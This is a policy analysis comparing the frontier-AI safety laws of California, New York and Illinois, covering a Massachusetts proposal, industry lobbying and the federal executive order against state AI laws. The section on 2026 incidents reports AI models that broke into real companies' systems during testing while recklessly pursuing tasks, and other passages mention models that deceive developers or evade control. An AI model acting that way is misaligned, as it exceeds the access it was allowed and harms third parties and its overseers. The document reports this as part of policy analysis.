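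xAI's two frameworks show how much can disappear in a revision. Suppose a new Grok model answered 8 out of 100 restricted questions on xAI's biology and chemistry test. Releasing it under the December framework would have broken the limit of 1 in 20, and so might have violated SB 53. Under the June framework the same release would break no stated limit. xAI now promises instead to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. An identical sentence appears in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, where the tiers take up several pages. xAI's framework doesn't set out any tiers. Brookings had wondered whether disclosures under SB 53 would "drift toward boilerplate", and this one did.

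xAI was no more forthcoming under California's separate law on training data, which it has challenged in court. Its disclosure states that Grok learned from public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data that xAI generated itself, amounting to "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens." Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. A reader learns almost nothing about what is in the data.

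Defenders of SB 53 reply that even a modest promise is public and binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a large developer must both publish its framework and put it into practice. A developer that weakens its promises must do so publicly, and customers and legislators can compare its promises with those of other companies.

In February 2026, an AI watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and so of possibly violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published commitments specific enough to compare with its conduct, so a company with vaguer commitments would not have faced it. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate compliance framework. The accusation may not have prompted this, since Anthropic had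 separated its binding and voluntary policies before the law took effect.

The reply is convincing for companies that already had detailed policies and a reputation for safety, because publicly weakening those policies would embarrass them. It is much less convincing for a company that doesn't mind looking less careful than its competitors.

### Carnegie's advice on checking the promises

State officials could make SB 53 more demanding through the way they apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on November 10, 2026, explains the trade-offs officials face in putting each component of the law into practice. The report is guidance for governments and was not designed to measure what companies did before and after the law.

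Several of them now work for organizations that SB 53 affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, joined OpenAI. Michael Chen moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but readers should bear in mind that two of them now work for regulated companies.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a bargain. Because developers hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues think early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed to make the frameworks, and how to sort incoming incident reports will shape California's approach for years. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government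 receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation sees far less verification in the law than Carnegie does. The statute gives officials some basis for checking companies, but legislators dropped independent audits from the bill, so California often has only the company's own account to check. Carnegie effectively concedes in its recommendations that the law's verification system is unfinished.

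Carnegie credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois and suggests that California's experience could inform federal policy. This influence on other legislatures doesn't establish that companies changed what they do in states without such a law.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from several leading developers entered outside systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. Another case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data online. It appears to be the break-in that four nonprofits described in their November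 lawsuit against the largest developers.

Critics complained that SB 53 defines reportable incidents too narrowly to cover events like these, because the definition includes little besides actual harm and models that deceive their developers. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, and nobody appears to have been hurt. The law therefore probably did not require the company to report them, but Anthropic disclosed them publicly anyway.

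Legislators themselves had narrowed the definition with late amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That fits badly with the act's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), where the legislature called timely reports essential for informing the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". A break-in that injures nobody is an example of an emerging risk, but the final text may not require developers to report it.

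California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to act. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office is also monitoring whether the industry complies with California's laws. The subpoena doesn't mean that OpenAI broke SB 53, but it can require the company to hand over records that the act does not. The affected company was in New York, but Bonta can easily investigate because OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco. California is home to most of the large developers, so it can police their conduct nationwide in a way that few other states could, even where its safety statute is weak.

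Newsom also responded with a September 18 order seeking stronger duties for developers, and recommendations for such duties followed on November 18. Neither can amend SB 53, so broadening the definition of a reportable incident would require a vote of the legislature. Even then, the reports would go only to California. Officials elsewhere would have to rely on the state's anonymized annual summary or pass their own reporting laws.

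## New York and Illinois: copying California's law and adding to it

From January 2027, frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to New York and Illinois as well as California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect that month. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use "the same core regulatory template".

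New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53 three months before Newsom signed California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it on California's model.

### How New York's bill changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, introduced by Assemblymember Alex Bores, on June 12, 2025. Its most important rule banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a crime that a model committed with little human involvement. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, originally had the same ban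 and that SB 53 does not.

The ban would have let New York judge whether a release was too dangerous. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and the developer's safety policy allows the release anyway. The state could have sued under the June bill because the risk was unreasonable, but under SB 53 the developer breaks no rule if it follows its policy and describes it honestly.

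Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment as the condition of her approval. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and she signed it in March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendment removed the ban and a separate duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, and replaced them with SB 53's framework in nearly the same words. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" ten subjects and New York asks how they "handle" them, which probably makes no difference.

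New York also gave up a broader definition of a reportable incident. The June bill covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of a developer's controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. These were reportable even if no one was hurt, as long as there was demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased. Some of the break-ins of summer 2026 might well have met that definition, but they probably don't meet the current one, which matches California's.

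The rewrite made some rules stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 casualties to 50, and the law now covers models that evade their developer's control. The amended act also drops the June bill's exception for harm done by another person, which had applied unless the developer's own activities were a substantial factor and the harm was a foreseeable, probable result. It requires public reports on new models and covers the risks of models used inside the company, which the June bill did not specifically address.

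The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, while the amended act uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that had spent $150 million on computing and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty in the June bill. Under the amended act, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as reporting incidents.

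IAPP calls New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". New York replaced text that its legislature had already passed, which is good evidence that SB 53 influenced the state's law. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says OpenAI also pressed Hochul to match California's law instead of exceeding it. SB 53 gave OpenAI an enacted law to recommend in place of the ban. Without SB 53, Hochul might still have weakened the bill, but the result would have been less likely to resemble California's law.

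### What New York kept

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York also created a register. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the program's costs. The statement identifies the company's major owners and three people officials can contact. A developer that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day. For other violations, the maximum fine is $1 million the first time, as in California, and $3 million for repeat violations. New York has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower rules.

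Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That covers almost any commercial model, since New Yorkers can use it. The limit mainly helps the state defend the law in court, because the law does not regulate companies with no connection to New York. SB 53's lack of such a limit is probably its weakest constitutional point.

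Gluck's updated comparison also notes that New York's regulators can write rules under the act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's requirements could therefore diverge from California's without another vote by the New York legislature.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI*. The amended act does not require annual audits, although that paper lists them as a requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit as having "no analog in California or New York law".

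### Illinois requires an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, after votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. During the debate, Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified that three leading developers' own evaluations had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

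Illinois legislators combined California's and New York's laws and added an audit requirement. They took the definitions, safety framework and whistleblower rules from California, and the 72-hour deadline, register and $3 million fine for repeat violations from New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying.

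The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for compliance have enough authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act entitles state officials only to the redacted version, though the attorney general might obtain more in a lawsuit.

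The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that covers frameworks, model reports and false statements. It does not judge whether a model is safe, so it would have to accept even a promise as weak as OpenAI's that the company "may solicit" outside advice.

Still, an audit could expose some weak frameworks. The law requires a framework to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor might report the missing risk tiers in xAI's June 2026 framework as a deviation. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to look for such problems, though the attorney general can choose to.

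#### When the duties begin

Press accounts disagree about when SB 315 starts, partly because the act has no general effective date and postpones only some of its duties. Tokmakov gives January 1, 2028, for all the requirements, and also puts the damage threshold for a catastrophe at $1 million when the statute says $1 billion. According to Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read with the dates in the statute, that gives the following schedule:

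- **January 1, 2027:** Developers must report incidents, describe new models and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also register and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
- **January 1, 2028:** Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.
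- **January 1, 2029:** The state's first annual report on incidents is due, with anonymized totals.

During 2027, large developers must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't yet require. California and New York will both require one by then, so this small gap would matter only if those requirements were not in effect.

#### Other additions

Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California. SB 315 repeats SB 53's protections for employees who manage the risk of serious incidents, and also amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Another section prevents cities such as Chicago from setting their own rules for frontier models.

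Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. California's exemption is easier to qualify for but narrower, since federal guidance can replace only the state's incident-reporting rules. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore replace those rules in California while leaving every duty in Illinois in place.

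### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who would do this work. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a state registry of evaluators. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that Newsom had asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the companies building the most powerful systems, and what should count as an adequate audit. Either requirement would probably take another statute.

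For now, Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system for auditors. California is building something like one, a registry of evaluators, though it does not require audits. A developer could use an evaluator from that registry for its Illinois audit, and the two states' rules would then work together, but neither legislature planned this.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both California laws, warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. Illinois addresses part of this problem by banning financial ties and payments that depend on results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

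When the first Illinois audits appear, it may be hard to tell how much the law changed. The heads of leading AI companies committed to independent third-party evaluations after the break-ins of summer 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic's voluntary policy also already provides for outside review of its risk reports. It would be easier to credit the law with audits of legal compliance, which are different from evaluations of what a model can do.

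### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 (amendment signed March 2026) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Stated reach | Any frontier developer | Models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Any frontier developer, but registration depends on activity in Illinois |
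| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who manage incident risk | No provision | Employees who manage incident risk, and any employee who reports a violation |
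| State agency's power | Recommend changes | Write rules | Recommend changes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

John Bailey, who compared the laws for the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The table supports his emphasis on what the laws share. The duties that affect models most, publishing a framework and following it, are the same in all three states, and most of the differences concern filings.

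The patchwork of state laws that the industry warned about is mild for frontier developers, because a developer can satisfy all three laws at once. A report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and a framework audited for Illinois can be the same one that California requires. The register entries and incident forms are extra paperwork, but the companies that must file most of it have more than $500 million in revenue.

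### Do three states hold 40 percent of the AI market?

People who see the three laws as a national standard sometimes claim that California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. The population figure is right, since official estimates put about 72 million of the country's 340 million people in the three states in 2024, or 21 percent. The 40 percent figure appears to have no published method and could mean several things.

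If the three states' 40 percent share of the market refers to where AI companies are located, it might be too low, since most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. But the cost comparison depends on the share of a company's customers covered by the rule, not on where the company is located. If the 40 percent refers to customers, it is much harder to believe, because the three states have 20 percent of the population. Their people and businesses would have to buy about 2.7 times as much AI per resident as those in the rest of the country.

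ChatGPT usage data provide a partial check on the 40 percent claim. OpenAI (2025) reported that more than nine million Californians, about 23 percent of the state's population, used ChatGPT every week. If New York and Illinois had the same rate, the claim would be true of ChatGPT users only if fewer than 9 percent of people elsewhere used it weekly. That figure seems too low, because OpenAI ranked California only among the top five states for the share of residents using ChatGPT.

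AI spending could be more concentrated in the three states than AI use, since software companies in California and banks in New York buy a great deal of AI. As a rough guide, those states produced about $7.5 trillion of the country's $29 trillion GDP in 2024, or 26 percent. Their share of AI spending is plausibly somewhat higher, but nobody has shown that it reaches 40 percent.

The difference can affect the cost comparison, in which one national policy is cheaper when (1 − *s*)*C* < *F*. The table uses the same invented figures as before, $50 million for complying nationwide (*C*) and $35 million for keeping two versions (*F*).

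| Share of US business (*s*) | Cost of extending the rule to other states | One policy | Two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (population) | $40 million | $50 million | $45 million | Two versions |
| 26% (GDP) | $37 million | $50 million | $48 million | Two versions |
| 40% (the claim) | $30 million | $50 million | $55 million | One policy |

The company switches to one policy once the share passes 30 percent, so the 40 percent claim, if true, would change its decision, and the GDP figure would not. This result holds only because *F* falls in a narrow range. If *F* were below $30 million, the company would keep two versions even if the claim were true, and if *F* were above $40 million, it would use one policy even at 20 percent.

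For the main duties of the frontier laws, *F* is probably well above that range. A company that followed its framework in only some states would need separate models or safeguards. Extending the audit to other states should cost almost nothing, since one auditor examines the same framework wherever the company's customers are.

The three states could therefore set practice for frontier models with well under 40 percent of the market. Their size matters more to a company deciding whether to leave, and few companies would give up a quarter of the American economy to avoid an annual audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* similarly attributes the states' potential influence to their economic weight and the appeal of one common compliance standard.

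### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws in 2025. When Congress didn't, the company began lobbying states to pass laws it could accept. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard."

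Lehane reasoned that California, New York and Illinois, all heavily Democratic, would probably regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, so the company tried to influence what kind of rules they chose. He modeled the plan on the industry's success with state privacy laws, which privacy advocates mostly saw as favors to the companies. Lehane said the AI laws would be stronger, because OpenAI wanted them to increase public confidence in the technology.

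In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, the company had tried a different approach to the same problem. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat developers that followed federal or international safety frameworks as complying with state law. California agreed to only a small part of this, accepting federal standards for incident reports.

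By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was describing the three state laws as steps toward a common baseline, to be followed by a national standard and then an international framework, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also supports state efforts to align around SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The strategy worked in New York, where the final law is much closer to California's than the bill the legislature first passed. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed a bill that went beyond both earlier laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that has fought OpenAI over state legislation, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for the bill's audits. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin the year before over his work on SB 53, so he had little reason to praise the company.

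### Anthropic's stronger bills and the Massachusetts proposal

Anthropic has instead supported increasingly strict state laws. It was the only major developer to endorse SB 53, according to Tokmakov, and then backed bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local policy work, told Politico, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore."

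The Massachusetts proposal shows how far the two companies now differ. In July 2026 the state Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that large developers would need independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. An amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) would also require large developers to publish a risk report with an overall assessment of the catastrophic dangers.

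These reviews would go further than the Illinois audit because evaluators would judge the model's danger without relying on the developer's own guidelines. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model with weak protection against cyberattacks, and the company followed the framework exactly, an Illinois auditor would report that it had complied. A Massachusetts evaluator could publicly report that the model was dangerous. The proposal would restore one part of New York's original bill, an independent test of the risk, without the ban on release.

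Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said differences between states would create confusion without making anyone safer. OpenAI wants other states to adopt the Illinois rules. It warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks that worry lawmakers. Google also opposed the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

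Ryan describes reviews on a regular schedule, with no state approval required before a model's release. OpenAI's concern about delay still has some merit if companies decide to wait for a review before each release. Staff time may be a more serious problem, since experts who help an evaluator every four months have less time for the company's own tests.

Anthropic's support for stronger state laws also has limits. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz published and criticized the company's defense of a draft federal bill that would override some state AI safety rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, argued for common federal standards on disclosing tests and reporting incidents, the main subjects of the three state laws. He said the company would revise the draft to make clearer that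 states could still set standards for independent evaluators. He also said Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz replied that the draft wasn't one. Anthropic apparently sees strict state laws partly as a route to a federal rule that would replace some of them.

### Which strategy keeps a single standard

In January 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, described three possible outcomes for state AI laws in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges*. States may converge on the same law, settle on a few different models, or produce a patchwork that follows no pattern. If they settle on a few models, the strictest usually becomes the national standard. Ball thought early signs pointed to a patchwork, but he was writing about AI bills on every subject, including algorithmic pricing and companion chatbots.

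Reverse federalism aims for states to adopt the same law. In theory, this is the more reliable way to keep one standard, because a company that complies in one state complies in all of them. But unlike with car emissions, any legislature can add to the law it copies, and Illinois did so seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

OpenAI had pressed New York to match California's law, but by August 2026 it was asking Massachusetts to match Illinois's. The uniform standard had changed, and companies will have to hire auditors as a result. If Massachusetts passes its proposal and OpenAI eventually accepts it, the standard could change again.

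Anthropic's approach leads to different state laws, but a company can still follow one policy if each new law adds duties without contradicting the earlier ones. Developers would follow the strictest law, and for rules about models they would probably follow it everywhere. The state with the most demanding law could therefore set the standard for the whole country.

Some industry groups consider even the Illinois audit a break with uniformity. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups called the American Innovators Network, complained that it violated the original principle behind the national standard and was an expensive burden for startups with few or no lawyers. The objection about expense is wrong for nearly all startups, because the audit applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection about uniformity is stronger, because each exception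 makes the next one easier for other legislatures to justify.

Neither strategy would work if the rules contradicted each other, but the three frontier laws don't. The Massachusetts proposal doesn't appear to conflict with them either, although it might require a company to release details that it could redact in Illinois. OpenAI's approach would keep the text of the laws more uniform, while Anthropic's would probably make the rules stricter but keep companies' practices uniform.

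### Who chooses the rules

Critics object that in both cases the companies have too much influence over the rules they must follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* says AI companies are doing everything they can to "work the refs". Bordelon found that OpenAI lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws, which create few new legal liabilities for the company and avoid large fines. Industry-funded political committees are also spending millions of dollars on state races.

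New York is the critics' best example, because the state gave up a ban on dangerous releases for a law close to what OpenAI wanted. Illinois is a weaker example, because OpenAI supported the audit there and legislators could demand more than California had. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab took a middle position. He called the requirements modest for the scale of the technology and argued that officials should treat them as a foundation for stricter rules.

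The dispute over Massachusetts also shows that the companies don't all want the same thing. Legislators can use the disagreements between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to their advantage, for example by citing one developer's support for a rule when its competitors call it unworkable. This gives them more freedom to legislate than they would have if the industry were united. Even so, it is hard to find a frontier safety law that passed without the support of at least one of the companies it regulates.

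CSIS found a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest frontier AI bills failed and more modest ones that reflected existing industry practice became law. SB 1047 and New York's original ban were among the strict proposals that failed, and a frontier safety bill in Utah also failed in 2026. Companies may have blocked whatever they disliked, or governors such as Newsom and Hochul, whose states have large technology industries, may have wanted modest laws anyway. The evidence doesn't separate these explanations well, because the lobbying and the governors' own preferences both favored modest laws.

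If only rules close to current practice pass, a national standard built from state laws would mostly keep companies from abandoning what they already do. The Illinois audit goes somewhat further because it makes companies pay an outsider to check their compliance.

Massachusetts would be a clearer exception if it passed its review requirement. The state House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 without any frontier AI rules, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. Governor Maura Healey, who is also trying to attract AI companies to the state, left the rules out of her original proposal. The bill dies if the legislature doesn't pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

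## The December 2025 executive order, and its effect in Colorado and Utah

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July, and Republican leaders had dropped another in early December, so Trump turned to the federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls on Congress to write a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until Congress does, the order directs agencies to act against the state laws the administration considers most onerous.

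Trump complained that fifty sets of rules are hard for companies, especially startups, to follow. He also objected that some states regulate business beyond their borders and make companies build ideological bias into their models. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results".

### What the agencies have to do

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Needs the Commerce list? |
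|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | January 10, 2026 | No |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No |
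| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Yes |
| All agencies with discretionary grants | Decide whether to withhold them from states that enforce such laws | None | No |

Two other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list. Without it, there are no listed states to deny broadband money to, and the FCC's 90-day period never starts.

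The broadband condition is a narrower version of Senator Cruz's plan from June 2025. It covers only "non-deployment" funds, the program money left after states have paid to build internet connections, and it applies only as far as federal law allows. Congress created the program in 2021 without a condition about AI laws, so a state that lost money could go to court to challenge the department's power to add one.

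Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. The draft cannot propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers (except permitting rules), or a state government's own use of AI. These limits apply only to the draft, so the Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law.

### What a year of the order produced

On January 9, 2026, a day before the Justice Department's deadline, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, a memo creating a group whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The department then went to court in at least two cases, both of which xAI had started. In April it joined the company's suit against Colorado. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of real people, arguing that the ban was written too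 broadly, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. Neither law concerns the safety of frontier models.

ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in an October memo. The new group took over the old one's staff and open cases, but suing states is now a small part of the work. It mainly coordinates action against foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI.

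The FTC missed its deadline by 16 weeks. On July 1, 2026, its two sitting commissioners voted to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement, and comments closed on July 31. By late November the statement was still a proposal.

The order's other parts have produced fewer visible results. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's federal moves against state AI laws covered the order, the White House's legislative proposal and the FTC statement, but mentioned no Commerce Department list, broadband notice or FCC proceeding. Whether or not the Commerce Department has published its list, the threat of one did not stop Illinois from passing its frontier law in July.

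### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, a president's order can override a state law only if it carries out a power that Congress or the Constitution gave the president. Trump cited no statute giving him power over state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". If Illinois sued a developer for skipping its annual audit, the developer could not use the order as a defense.

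The president can direct government lawyers to make arguments that a judge may accept. The order suggests that state laws burden interstate commerce, which is a weak argument against SB 53 after the Supreme Court's pork ruling. It also suggests that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. That argument requires a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and the FTC has tried to supply one.

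### The administration's best legal argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but has no clause overriding state law, so the commission relies on implied preemption. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the commission's reasoning. AI companies lead customers to expect that a system will try to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the system toward another goal deceives them. A state law that requires this steering therefore requires deception, and federal law overrides it.

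Suppose a company sells banks a program that predicts which loan applicants will repay, and the program approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The company worries that a state will hold it liable for the gap, so it quietly adjusts the women's scores. In the FTC's view, the company has misled any bank that believes it is buying the most accurate prediction, and wanting to comply with state law is no defense.

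But no state required the company to hide the adjustment. It could tell the bank and obey both laws, and the commission accepts that truthful disclosure avoids liability, though a notice "buried in terms of service" might not be enough. Arnold & Porter therefore describes a stronger version of the argument, that a court may strike down a state law that obstructs the federal law's purpose even if a company can obey both. The FTC could argue that Colorado pushes developers to alter their systems in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely.

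That is the administration's best argument, but it is unlikely to succeed. Making deception somewhat more tempting falls well short of frustrating a ban on deception. The commission would also be stating its view of an existing statute, not issuing a binding regulation, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF, 2026). The group also said the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. According to *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026), even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the plan would work.

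The theory would do little against the frontier safety laws in any case. A model trained to refuse questions about making pathogens departs from what some users ask for, but its developer can say so in the safety framework it has to publish. The more relevant parts of the order are the FCC's disclosure standard and an instruction to the Commerce Department to list laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The FCC standard is doubtful too, because Congress gave the agency power over communications networks and has never mentioned AI models.

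### Colorado's 2024 law

Unlike the frontier laws, Colorado's act, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to AI systems that play a significant part in decisions about jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care, housing and essential government services. Developers of these systems and the businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disadvantages for people of a particular race, sex or age. Businesses using the systems also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's effects every year.

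Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" in May 2024 and asked legislators to change it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Less than a month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that local businesses feared prohibitive costs and that "a state-by-state patchwork of regulation poses significant challenges" to a strong technology sector. Trump made the same complaint in his order 18 months later.

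Several bills to replace the law failed, and legislators postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026, after Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session. In the fall of 2025 he set up a working group of technology companies, business associations, civil liberties advocates and disability groups.

### Two lawsuits and a pause

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's act. The company argued that the act would force it to change its model's answers to fit the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. It also relied on due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause.

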